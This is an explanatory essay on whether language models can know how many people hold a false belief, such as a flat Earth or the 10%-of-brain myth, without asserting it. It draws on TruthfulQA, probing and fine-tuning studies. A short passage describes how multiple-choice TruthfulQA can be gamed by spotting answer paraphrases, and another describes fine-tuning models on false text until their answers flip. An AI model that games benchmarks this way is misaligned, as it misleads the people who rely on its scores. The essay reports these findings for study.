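# Whether a language model can know how many people hold a false belief without asserting it

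## Prevalence, assertion and confidence: what the question asks

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of a text. It learns to do this from a vast collection of human writing, which contains facts, mistakes people make about those facts, and sometimes remarks on how common the mistakes are. So a user can ask a model whether the Earth is flat, what share of Americans think it is, and how sure the model is of its first answer. An accurate and truthful model would answer "no", "about 2%" and "virtually certain that it is not". These answers are consistent because the first is about the planet, the second is about a population, and the third is about the model's confidence in the first.

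The difficulty is that a model learns all of this from the same text by the same procedure. Developers then train it further to stop it from repeating popular errors. Only experiments can settle whether this further training can remove the false assertion without damaging the model's knowledge of how common the belief is, and those experiments need to measure the three answers separately.

### Five quantities

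Prevalence is the share of people who hold a belief, as a survey would measure it. Corpus frequency is the share of relevant training text that asserts the belief. The two can differ widely because people seldom write down what they take for granted, while a few enthusiasts can fill many web pages. Their opponents may fill even more with rebuttals, which mention the belief without asserting it.

The other three quantities are measured from the model's answers. Its assertion rate is how often it affirms the claim when asked whether the claim is true. Its reported prevalence is the percentage it gives when asked how many people believe the claim. Its stated confidence is the probability it gives that the claim is true. In everyday speech, "how sure are you?" refers to the answer just given, so if a model says "no" when asked whether the Earth is flat and adds that it is 99% sure, its stated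 confidence in the claim is 1%.

Researchers can find the assertion rate by asking the model many times and counting its answers, or by reading the probability that it would choose each answer. These probabilities make up its answer distribution. Researchers can also ask the model how a whole group's answers divide (for example, what percentage say the Earth is round, say it is flat or are unsure). The percentages it writes are its verbalised distribution, and reported prevalence is one of them.

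For a false claim against which the evidence is overwhelming, an accurate and truthful model would give the following values.

| Quantity | 2% of people believe it | 60% of people believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 2% | 60% |
| Corpus frequency | not fixed by prevalence | not fixed by prevalence |
| Assertion rate | near 0% | near 0% |
| Reported prevalence | about 2% | about 60% |
| Stated confidence | near 0% | near 0% |

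A model that confuses truth with popularity might answer like a randomly chosen member of the public. It would then affirm the rare belief 2% of the time, which a tester would hardly notice, and the common one 60% of the time. Conversely, a model trained hard to reject a falsehood might report that nobody believes it, an error of 2 percentage points for the rare belief and 60 for the common one. Even a stated confidence of 2% in a flat Earth is ambiguous, because the model could be reading the evidence generously or reporting the survey figure by mistake. A majority belief is therefore a better test than a rare one of whether a model keeps truth and popularity separate.

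### A rare belief and a common one

The figure for the flat Earth comes from a YouGov online poll of Americans in February 2018. YouGov's announcement, *Just 66% of millennials firmly believe that the earth is round*, reported that 2% "resolutely say the earth is flat" and 84% believe it is round. The question was "Do you believe that the world is round or flat", and the 2% chose "I have always believed the world is flat". The other options were to have always believed it is round, or to have held either view and recently come to doubt it. Scientific American's *Yes, Flat-Earthers Really Do Exist* points out that this wording mixes past and present beliefs. The 2% is also somewhat uncertain, because YouGov's report covered 8,215 respondents, but the spreadsheet it later supplied covered 10,374, of whom only 1.28% chose the flat-Earth answer. YouGov did not explain the difference.

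A plainer British question gave a similar result. In February 2019 YouGov asked 2,039 people in the United Kingdom how true the statement "The Earth is flat" was, and according to Scientific American's *Flat-Earthery, British Style*, 1% called it definitely true and 2% probably true. Surveys that ask whether people agree with a claim find more believers. The Carsey School of Public Policy's *Conspiracy vs. Science* reported that around 10% of Americans agreed with conspiracy claims, including the flat Earth, in 2021. In April and May 2025 the school asked 1,134 US adults about the statement "The Earth is flat, not shaped like a globe", and 24% agreed or were unsure. Wording can account for part of the gap. Researchers told IGCC, a University of California institute, that measured belief in a conspiracy can be up to 50 percent larger when choosing "agree" means endorsing the conspiracy. "About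 2%" is shorthand for firm, declared belief among Americans in 2018. A model that replied "10%" to a loosely worded question would not be plainly wrong, so a fair test has to specify the population, the date and the wording.

Live Science's *Busted! Most in US Believe Brain Disease Myths* reported a poll of more than 2,000 Americans by Harris Interactive for the Michael J. Fox Foundation. Mental Floss' *Do You Use Only 10% of Your Brain?* dates the poll to 2013. In it, 65% agreed that "People only use 10 percent of their brains on a daily basis." The claim is false. According to Live Science, brain imaging shows that people use all of the brain over the course of a day, though not every part at full capacity at once. The Association for Psychological Science's *Myth* states that a healthy person's entire brain is constantly active, even in sleep.

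Sixty per cent is a round figure for this belief, and again it depends on who is asked. *Taking an educational psychology course improves neuroscience literacy* cites a survey of the Brazilian public by Herculano-Houzel in which 59% of respondents with college degrees believed that "We use only 10% of the brain". In *Dispelling the Myth*, a web survey of American volunteers, only 36% of 3,045 members of the public marked "We only use 10% of our brain" as true. Everyone in that group had at least some college education and had chosen to take a quiz about the brain, so the lower figure is probably a poor guide to Americans at large. A majority of the same group (59%) endorsed another idea that the survey scored as a myth, that sugary drinks and snacks make children less attentive.

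### Base models, post-training, calibration and probes

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. During training, its developers run it on an enormous quantity of text, compare the probabilities it assigns at each point with the word that actually comes next, and adjust the numbers inside the network to make that word a little more probable. This procedure does not reward truth as such. After "Is the Earth flat?", a base model may continue with an answer, another quiz question or an angry forum reply. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call a false answer an imitative falsehood if the model gives it because such answers are likely in its training text.

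Post-training is the later training that shapes how the model answers. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, train it on people's preferences between competing answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The best-known chat assistants have been trained with some mixture of these methods. Each method changes the network's shared internal numbers rather than finding and correcting a single entry for, say, the shape of the Earth. Those numbers also encode what the model has learned about public opinion, so changing them can have side effects.

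A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the claims are true, so that about 80% of the claims to which it gives 80% are true. Calibration is a property of many answers taken together, so a single answer about the flat Earth cannot show it. A model can be perfectly calibrated without being useful, for example by answering "50%" to every claim on a list where half are true. Calibration depends on whether the claims are true, not on how many people believe them, so a model that gave 60% to every claim that 60% of people believe would be badly calibrated if most of those claims were false.

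As a model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these activations to test what information they carry. To build a probe for truth, a researcher collects the activations *h* for many sentences known to be true or false, then fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w·h* + *b* is positive for the true sentences and negative for the false ones. If the score also classifies new sentences correctly, *w* is a truth direction, a direction in the activations along which true and false statements separate. Success shows that the activations carry this information, though the model may not use it.

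### Asserting, believing and knowing

Counting assertions makes sense only if a sentence can also be used without being asserted. To assert something is to vouch for one's own belief in it. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models take account of this, using a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. A pupil can, however, sensibly read "It is raining" off a worksheet and add that she does not believe it. Zheng and colleagues asked 12 models whether such speakers made sense. When the speaker was reading aloud instead of asserting, acceptance of the odd sentence rose by 40 percentage points on average, and by 53 when the models reasoned step by step first. The same change raised acceptance of an ordinary sentence by only 15 points, or 6 with step-by-step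 reasoning.

So the models distinguish stating a claim from vouching for it, at least when they judge somebody else. Zheng and colleagues doubt that this reflects much understanding. Some models named Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning traces, and what the models accepted as listeners did not match what they would say as speakers. This looks more like a remembered rule about odd sentences than an understanding of speakers' obligations. Reporting how many people hold a belief requires less understanding, because "Most Americans believe it" is an ordinary assertion about Americans, and a true one in the case of the brain myth.

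Philosophers dispute whether a model has beliefs of its own. Researchers can avoid this dispute by using a minimal notion of belief, as Hase, Kozareva and colleagues did in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021). Following Daniel Dennett, they treat a belief as a state that carries information, separate from any wish or goal. They test for beliefs by checking whether a model gives the same answer when a question is paraphrased and whether it accepts what follows from that answer. The models they tested had about 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), which was small even for 2021, and their answers were consistent across paraphrases less than 70% of the time.

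Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the same idea into a test of prediction. They put 16 differently framed questions to a model about each of 500 cases, for example patients who might have chronic kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then supposed that one hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision the assumed link is

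log-odds of "yes" = *a* + *b* × log-odds of *z*,

with *a* and *b* fitted to each question, so that the chance of a "yes" moves steadily in one direction as *z* rises. Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models the predictions put the withheld answers in the right order in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons, and for weaker models they did much worse. The probabilities that capable models stated were also fairly good measurements of *z*, which is a reason to take stated confidence seriously as a measurement. All the cases involved real uncertainty, though (kidney disease, hidden roles in the party game Werewolf, the results of social science experiments). Popular misconceptions were not among them, and carrying the result over to flat Earths is an extrapolation.

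In this thin sense, a model believes a claim to the extent that its answers across many prompts are consistent with the claim being true. It knows how common a belief is if it gives roughly the right figure across different wordings of the question, or if a probe can read that figure from its activations. These two kinds of evidence may conflict, and there is no agreed way to decide between them. Lin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it would be hard to decide systematically whether a model "really 'knows'" an answer that it fails to give. Neither kind of evidence implies anything about inner experience.

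### What would count as success

Hase and colleagues also worked out how to judge a change to a single belief. If an update changes a model's answer on whether a viper is a vertebrate, its answers to paraphrases of that question should change too, along with its answers on anything the new answer entails, such as whether a viper has a brain. Its answers on related but logically independent matters, such as whether a viper is venomous, should stay the same. The number of people who believe a claim is likewise related to the claim but logically independent of it. Training a model to reject the myth that most of the brain lies idle should therefore change its answer to "Does most of the brain lie idle?" but not its answer to "How many Americans think so?"

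Post-training therefore succeeds if the assertion rate for false claims falls to near zero and the error in reported prevalence is no larger than the base model's. The error for one claim is |*r* − *p*|, where *r* is the reported prevalence and *p* is the surveyed prevalence. If the base model reports that 50% of people believe the brain myth and the true figure is 60%, its error is 10 points. Post-training that moves the report to 55% reduces the error to 5 points, but post-training that moves it to 20% raises the error to 40 points and so fails, even if the model now firmly denies the myth.

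A low average error can hide a model's failure on common beliefs. If nine beliefs have a prevalence of 2% and one has a prevalence of 60%, a model that reports zero for all ten has an average error of only 7.8 points, so rare and common beliefs need separate scores. A low assertion rate can also mislead. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting a false statement, so a model could score perfectly by replying "No comment" to every question. Asking about prevalence would expose that model, because it would give no figure. To detect a model that gives good prevalence figures but denies every claim, true or false, testers also have to include true claims and check that the model affirms them.

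## How predicting text leads a model to repeat a false belief

When a writer repeats a popular mistake, a base model predicts the text better if it gives the mistake a higher probability than the truth. How often the model states the mistake as fact depends on its training text, how the user asks, and how the software picks an answer from the model's probabilities.

### The prediction loss

Developers measure how well a model predicts text by its loss, which they train it to minimize. If the model gave probability *q* to the word that came next, its loss on that word is −log *q*. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 for a word given probability 1, 0.69 for a word given 0.5, and 4.6 for a word given 0.01. The loss on a text is the average over its words (strictly, tokens, which are often fragments of words).

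Take the myth that people use only 10% of their brains. Suppose that wherever the training text asks whether this is so, the answer is "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. A model that gives "yes" the probability *q* then has an average loss of

*L*(*q*) = −0.6 log *q* − 0.4 log(1 − *q*).

The slope of this curve is −0.6/*q* + 0.4/(1 − *q*), which is zero only at *q* = 0.6, where the loss is 0.67. A model that gave "yes" a probability of 1%, as a well-informed and truthful speaker might, would have a loss of 2.77, and training would push it towards 60%.

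The argument works for any number of possible next words. Let *p*(*w*|*c*) be the frequency with which the word *w* follows the context *c* in the text, and *q*(*w*|*c*) the probability the model gives it. The average loss in that context is

−Σ *p*(*w*|*c*) log *q*(*w*|*c*) = *H*(*p*) + *D*(*p*‖*q*).

The first term, the entropy, measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can reduce it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the text's frequencies. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. So the loss is lowest when the model reproduces how often each continuation follows the preceding text, whether or not the continuation is true.

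Training puts far less pressure on a model to repeat a rare falsehood than a common one. If "yes" follows the flat-Earth question 2% of the time, a model that assigns it a probability of 1% has an excess loss of 0.004. For the brain myth, the same 1% probability gives an excess loss of 2.09, more than 500 times as much.

Real models only approximate this minimum. Most contexts in a large collection of text occur once, so a model has to generalise from similar ones with a limited number of parameters. Low loss may also require some internal record of which claims are true, because a careful encyclopaedia would continue a passage differently from a careless forum post. Probes do find truth directions in trained models.

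The model is also trained to predict sentences about public opinion. After "The share of Americans who believe this is", the most likely continuation is a number from a poll, so a model lowers its loss by learning that number. The loss doesn't force a model to give up predicting "Yes" after a question about the brain to learn "65%" after a question about Americans, because the contexts are different. However, sentences that report polls are probably much rarer than sentences that repeat or rebut the myth.

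### Why prevalence does not fix the assertion rate

If the training text were a survey with one answer from each member of the public, a belief held by 2% of people would get a "yes" 2% of the time. Web text doesn't represent everyone equally, so statements affirming the belief can appear more or less often than that.

Suppose the 2% of people who think the Earth is flat each wrote fifty times as much about its shape as everyone else. They would then produce about half of all text on the question (0.02 × 50 = 1.00 units, against 0.98 from everyone else). If they wrote no more than anyone else, they would produce 2%. The same arithmetic applies to the brain myth, but its believers have little reason to campaign for it, while science writers have some reason to campaign against it. A belief held by 60% of people could easily have a corpus frequency of 30%, or of 80% if most writers mention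 it in passing as a known fact.

A model learns from rebuttals that "the Earth is flat" is likely to follow "A few people still insist that" and unlikely to follow "Photographs from orbit confirm that". A base model may therefore be very familiar with a heavily debunked claim and still rarely assert it.

The prompt matters because it is evidence about who is writing. If *s* stands for a kind of source, the probability of a "yes" is

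*P*(yes | prompt) = Σ *P*(*s* | prompt) × *P*(yes | *s*, prompt).

Invented figures show how strong this effect can be. Suppose the answer to the flat-Earth question is "yes" in 0.1% of ordinary sources and 95% of flat-Earth websites. If a plain quiz question makes it 99% likely that the source is ordinary, the model answers "yes" about 1% of the time. If the prompt instead opens with a complaint that NASA fakes its photographs, and this makes it 80% likely that the source is a flat-Earth website, the model answers "yes" 76% of the time, even though it has learned nothing new.

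A sober prompt may do little to lower the assertion rate for a common myth. It makes flat-Earth believers an unlikely source because their websites have a recognisable tone. But people who believe the brain myth write school essays, self-help books and advertisements, and most of what they write looks like everybody else's text.

### From probabilities to answers

Once the model has produced its probabilities, software has to pick an answer from them. The usual control is a number called the temperature, *T*. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and divides by the total so that the results again add up to 1:

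*q*ᵢ′ = *q*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *q*ⱼ^(1/*T*).

At a temperature of *T* = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At *T* = 0.5, the software squares each probability and divides the result by the sum of the squares. If there are two possible answers, a false one that starts at 2% falls to 0.0004 / (0.0004 + 0.9604), or 0.04%. One that starts at 60% rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%.

| Temperature | False answer that starts at 2% | False answer that starts at 60% |
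|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 2% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 69% |
| 0.25 | 0.00002% | 84% |
| Always the likeliest answer | 0% | 100% |

When there are two possible answers, lowering the temperature raises the probability of whichever starts above 50%, so it suppresses a minority error and amplifies a majority one. If the software always picks the most likely answer (greedy decoding), the model never says the Earth is flat and always repeats the brain myth. Temperature cannot correct the common error because it never changes which answer is more likely. Preference training can, because it changes the probabilities before sampling.

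With more than two possible answers, a false one can be the most likely without having a majority. If a false answer has a probability of 40% and three differently worded true answers have 20% each, greedy decoding produces the false one, even though the true answers total 60%. Software also usually applies the temperature to one token at a time, so the table is exact only when the first token determines the answer, as "yes" or "no" does. Reports of an assertion rate need to include the temperature, because the same model could assert the same myth 60% or 100% of the time depending on that setting.

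### TruthfulQA and its results in 2021

TruthfulQA, which Lin and colleagues published in 2021, is the best-known measurement of these errors. Its original results are out of date, but they show unusually clearly how models behaved when they had little training beyond text prediction.

The test has 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law, conspiracies and proverbs. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, asked GPT-3 (an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters) each one several times, and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380 without testing them on the model. This process overrepresents GPT-3's errors, and its score therefore does not estimate how often it erred on ordinary questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-3 averaged 0.21 for truth over all the questions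 and 0.28 over the unfiltered ones, so the filter was not the main reason for the low scores. Each question comes with true and false reference answers and a source, but no figure for how many people hold the misconception.

In the main test, models answered each question in a full sentence, using greedy decoding, and human judges marked whether the answer was true. The judges also marked whether it was informative, since "I have no comment" counts as true. A person with internet access who answered 250 of the questions gave true answers 94% of the time. The table shows the results for versions of GPT-3.

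| GPT-3 version and prompt | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters, default | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion, default | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion, default | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion, default | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| 175 billion, "harmful" | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |
| 175 billion, "helpful" | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |

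Larger models were less truthful, although they did better than smaller ones on most other tests at the time. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. The last column shows that some of the decline came from small models giving true but uninformative answers. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version that didn't offer such answers, so this can't explain the whole decline. No model did significantly better than guessing on that version.

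Lin and colleagues checked whether the questions were simply confusing. They changed one to three words in each question so that it no longer touched on a misconception, and larger models then did better than smaller ones. For instance, GPT-3 wrongly gave China as the origin of fortune cookies but correctly gave the United States as the origin of chocolate chip cookies. Rewording the original questions made little difference. GPT-Neo and GPT-J, a separate family of models that had not been used to filter the questions, also did worse on the original questions as model size increased. When asked what percentage of the brain a human typically uses, GPT-J answered "about 20 percent", a distorted and equally false version of the myth. These checks make imitation the most likely explanation for a large share of the errors, although Lin and colleagues could not rule out subtler weaknesses related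 to the questions' meaning.

The prompts produced the largest differences. The harmful prompt gave three sample answers in the voice of a conspiracy theorist. The helpful one introduced a Professor Smith, who was told to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. With the same model and questions, truthfulness ranged from 12.5% to 58.1% depending on the prompt, as one would expect if a prompt selects a kind of source. But nearly all of the helpful prompt's advantage over the default came from non-answers. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%.

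Sampling at a temperature of 1 did not reverse the trend with model size, so the falsehoods were evidently not caused only by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word.

### What the benchmark came to measure

Researchers later adopted the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA because it is easy to score. In the 2021 study, Lin and colleagues computed the probability of each reference answer separately, so the model never saw the options side by side. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025) explains that it later became common to show a model all the answers at once and ask it to choose. Several of the wrong answers are often paraphrases of one another. Since only one option can be correct, a model can discard the paraphrases and pick the odd one out without knowing anything about the subject. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision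 tree could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the question.

The benchmark's creators responded with a version that has two options per question, but that version also contains clues to the right answer. *Judging by the Cover*, a University of Utah project, tested how well superficial features of the answers separate true from false. The project had to discard 314 of the 790 answer pairs before the test's accuracy fell close to chance. These clues make many later multiple-choice scores hard to interpret, but they don't affect the 2021 results, in which human judges marked sentences that models wrote without being given options.

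The decline with size did not last either. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined each model's results on a dozen ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then checked how closely models' rankings on TruthfulQA followed it. For 26 chat models, the correlation was 81.2%, about the same as between American students' scores on the SAT and ACT mathematics tests, and the correlation with computation used in training was 83.1%. Even for 27 base models, the correlation with capability was 69.7%.

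That last figure means that text prediction does not necessarily produce the 2021 trend. The loss rewards matching the text in context, and a stronger base model may be better at recognising that a carefully phrased question calls for a careful answer. Its training text may also contain more debunking, or even the benchmark itself. Ren and colleagues' correlations cannot separate these explanations. A high score today mostly indicates a capable model. It is little evidence of whether the model distinguishes a widespread belief from a true one, and no evidence of whether it knows how widespread the belief is.

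### When right and wrong are equally common

Nobody knows exactly how often GPT-3's training text asserted each myth, so TruthfulQA cannot show what a model does when truth and falsehood are equally frequent. For the single-author preprint *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) controlled this balance by generating the text, then trained small models on it from scratch. The text contained 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one.

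In one version of the text the errors were random, such as 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* = 2*x* + 11 (the correct result is 2*x* + 15). In another version a single false rule applied to every problem of a given type. Brackets, for instance, always expanded as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*. Krestnikov then measured the correct solution's share of the probability:

share = *P*(correct) / [*P*(correct) + Σ *P*(falseᵢ)],

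where the sum covers every error that the generating program could have made, 12 per problem on average. Since each problem appeared once right and once wrong, a model that merely matched the frequencies would score 50%.

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution scored 59.0% against random errors, and 59.4% on a second set of problems built differently. Against the consistent false rule it scored 48.8%. The false solutions tended to be slightly shorter, and shorter strings get higher probabilities, so Krestnikov also compared only solutions of equal length, which gave 49.3%. The models slightly favoured the correct solution when the errors were random, but not when the errors all followed the same false rule.

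Most earlier tests compared the correct answer with only one wrong answer, which exaggerates a model's preference for truth. A model might put 50% on the correct solution and 50% on mistakes, split evenly among ten because it cannot tell which will occur. The correct solution then beats any single mistake by 50% to 5%, so the model appears to favour the truth strongly although it has no preference. In Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models, the 59.0% became 77.6% when he counted only the one error that the text contained. The correct solution also won 87.4% of pairwise comparisons of average probability per token. On the main collection, it won 72 to 89% of such comparisons in smaller models, although its share of the total probability was below 50%.

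The smallest models' shares were too low because those models spread probability over strings that never occurred. On the second collection, models with 12 million or more parameters preferred correct solutions. Krestnikov also withdrew the explanation in his first version that models prefer truth because it is easier to compress. When he used two false rules instead of one, pairwise accuracy rose from 47% to 79%, while the share of probability stayed at about 48%.

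Popular misconceptions resemble the consistent rule much more than the random errors. People who believe the brain myth all repeat the same 10%, so the wrong answer's probability isn't split among several figures. In another of Krestnikov's experiments, a consistent false rule made up 60% of the text, and a model with 3.5 million parameters preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. When the rule made up 80% of the text, the model did so in 90%. Pairwise comparison is fair here because each problem has only one false solution. However, the 72% is the share of problems on which the model preferred the false solution, not the probability that it would give that solution.

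A false rule did not always match the truth, even when it was consistent. When the rule altered only the first multiplication in a problem, the correct solution scored 55.6% at 86 million parameters, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this. He then tested adding checks that linked a problem to other areas of mathematics, so that the false rule would conflict with something else in the text. The correct solution won 60.5% of pairs at 86 million parameters with the checks and 51.4% without them. This result is only suggestive, because he did not repeat the test with the better measure, but it points to a difference between the two running examples. A flat Earth conflicts with ordinary text about time zones, flights and satellites, whereas few everyday texts depend on how much of the brain people use.

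These models were tiny by current standards. Krestnikov found the same contrast between random and consistent errors in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, but all of the closely controlled tests used formal mathematics, and he makes no claims about commercial systems. The experiments do rule out the idea that text prediction automatically favours truth.

### Adding false text to a trained model

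Krestnikov's models started with no knowledge. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, instead started with models that already knew the facts and continued training them on new text, as developers do to keep a model up to date. They used four sizes of Qwen2.5, an openly available model family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The new text covered 52 simple facts in many styles, from news reports to forum posts. Some passages stated a fact correctly, and others gave a plausible falsehood, such as that the tiger, rather than the cheetah, is the fastest animal. The researchers varied the proportion of false statements.

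| False share of the new text | Share of answers that gave the falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, up to about 64% |

Churina and colleagues state in their abstract that more than 55% of answers flipped when 50% to 100% of the text was false, but their detailed results support that figure only when at least 90% of the text was false.

When half the text was false, the models gave the falsehood in less than a third of their answers. But typically 25 to 35% of the answers matched neither the truth nor the falsehood. Among the answers that matched one or the other, the false share works out at somewhere between 36% and 51%, which is not far from the proportion in the text, so the models resisted the falsehoods less than they first appeared to. Even when all the text was false, many answers did not give the falsehood. Earlier knowledge may have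 survived in those cases, or the training may have damaged the models' ability to answer at all. One sign of damage is that after more than 1,000 training steps, the models' attempts to justify their false answers broke down into loops and fragments.

The models' preferences stayed level over long stretches of training and then switched quickly to the falsehood. When the training text was entirely false, a visible shift came after about 1,000 steps. Part of this abruptness may come from the scoring, which recorded only whether the true or the false answer was more probable, so a gradual change would look sudden when the false answer overtook the true one. Familiar, concrete facts shifted further toward the falsehood than specialised ones, so being well known did not protect a fact.

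The experiment exaggerates what a routine update would do, because the new text contained only these 52 facts. A handful of flat-Earth pages among billions would have a much weaker influence. The experiment's results are more relevant to a falsehood that dominates the text on a narrow subject, as a majority belief might. Churina and colleagues also gave the altered models TruthfulQA, the best-known test of truthfulness, and a standard test of alignment with human preferences. Six of the eight comparisons showed no significant change. A model can therefore take on new false beliefs while its TruthfulQA score stays much the same.

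## How a model represents truth and who believes what

A base model that repeats the brain myth may lack any information marking the myth as false, or it may have that information and still predict "yes" because people so often write "yes". If the information is there, post-training only needs to connect it to the answer. Researchers use probes to look for this information, and could in principle also use them to look for knowledge of how common a belief is.

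### How to find a truth direction

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) developed a simple procedure on Meta's LLaMA-2 models. They used plain, undisputed statements about which country a city is in, which of two numbers is larger, or what a Spanish word means.

To find where a model might represent truth, Marks and Tegmark ran it on a prompt ending with the claim that Toronto is in Canada and saved its activations. Then they ran it on the same prompt with Chicago in place of Toronto, and swapped in the saved activations one position and one layer at a time. Some swaps moved the model's output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". One group of these influential activations were at the statement's last word and full stop, where the model has already processed the whole claim. Marks and Tegmark guessed that this group records whether the statement is true.

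The truth direction is then a difference of two averages:

*θ* = *μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻,

where *μ*⁺ is the mean activation over the true statements and *μ*⁻ is the mean over the false ones. To classify a new statement with activation *h*, the probe computes

*p*(*h*) = σ(*θ·h*), with σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)),

and calls the statement true if the result is above 0.5. Marks and Tegmark subtract the overall average from all activations beforehand, so the boundary lies midway between the two groups.

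Suppose activations had only two numbers, with a mean of (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. Then *θ* = (2, 0), and the overall average is (2, 1). Subtracting that average from a new statement's activation of (2.5, 4) leaves (0.5, 3), so *θ·h* = 1 and the probe outputs 0.73. The second number has no effect because its mean is the same for both groups. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

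It is important to test a probe on a new topic, because one trained on cities might have learned only about cities. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, although the two topics have little in common apart from truth and falsehood. Transfer was weaker in the model with 7 billion parameters. In 2025, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found that probes trained on single facts in Llama-3.1-8B also worked on statements joined by "and", and somewhat less well on those joined by "or".

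Negation caused more trouble. In one layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was almost perpendicular to the direction for the same statements with "not" in them. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a probe may partly detect close association. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, which makes "Beijing is in China" look true to the probe but misleads it on "Beijing is not in China". Training on both affirmative and negated statements improved transfer. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler confirmed the problem in 2024, showing, according to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), that a direction learned from affirmative statements alone mixes general truth with a second component that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated.

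Marks and Tegmark also checked whether their probes merely detected probable text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gave France the highest probability of any country, so the most probable sentence was false. For negated statements about translations, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was −0.89. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on statements of this kind, so the truth probes must have detected something other than probability.

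Finally, they tested whether the direction affects what the model does. They added *θ* to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model's verdict moved, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model treated them like true statements. With a direction from city statements and their negations, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85. Subtracting *θ* from true statements moved the verdict toward false, with a score of 0.97. These effects are large but not entirely specific to truth. In the same model, a direction built from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 when added to false statements and 0.54 when subtracted from true ones, possibly because truth and probability were closely correlated in the test statements.

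### Why predicting text could produce such a direction

The prediction loss does not reward truth itself, so a truth direction needs an explanation. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a claim that the Earth is flat should be less surprising after a claim that the moon landing was a hoax. A model can therefore predict the rest of a text better if it detects whether the statements so far are true or false.

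They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the labelled events were false. Two events from the same article were both false 0.09% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. This is weak support, because such labels record whether an event happened according to the text, and an article can truthfully report that something did not happen.

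The main evidence comes from a toy model. Each training text has four tokens: a subject *x*, an attribute *y*, another subject *x′* and another attribute *y′*. A true text might be "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". Both attributes are correct with probability *ρ*; otherwise the generating program draws both at random. The training texts are not labeled as true or random.

A model that has memorised the facts but ignores the first pair has to hedge on the last token, giving the correct attribute a probability of about *ρ*. If it can tell from the first pair which kind of text this is, it can be confident after a true pair and spread its bets after a false one. With a very large number of possible attributes, this lowers its average loss on the last token by

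*H*(*ρ*) = −*ρ* log *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log(1 − *ρ*).

The gain is 0.69 if half of the texts are true and only 0.056 if 99% are. Detecting falsehood helps most when reliable and unreliable texts are equally common.

The simplest version of the model has one attention layer, which averages information from the tokens so far. Training leads it to treat a subject and an attribute in opposite ways. "France" subtracts its own input signal and adds a prediction of "Paris". "Paris" adds the input signal of the subject it belongs to, France, and subtracts itself from the predictions. If these effects are equally strong, the sum for a true pair is

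−France + France + Paris − Paris = 0.

For the false pair "France, Rome" it is

−France + Italy + Paris − Rome,

where nothing cancels. The activation is therefore longer after a false pair than after a true one. The next step, layer normalisation, divides each activation by its length. After a true pair it divides by a smaller number, which leaves the prediction for the second subject strong. After a false pair it shrinks that prediction, and the model's probabilities become flatter. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that in this model no straight boundary separates true from false texts before normalisation, and that one does exist afterwards.

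They then trained a fuller version, which had to learn its own attention pattern, on 512 subjects with 99% true texts. It memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches. It then gave the memorised attribute a probability of nearly 1 even after a false pair, which raised its loss because the second attribute is random in that case. The linear separation appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches (roughly a million examples). At about the same time, the model began giving the memorised attribute a lower probability after a false pair. The separation took longer to appear when false texts were rarer, and did not appear at all in this version when every text was true. Small transformers trained on pairs of ordinary English sentences went through the same two phases.

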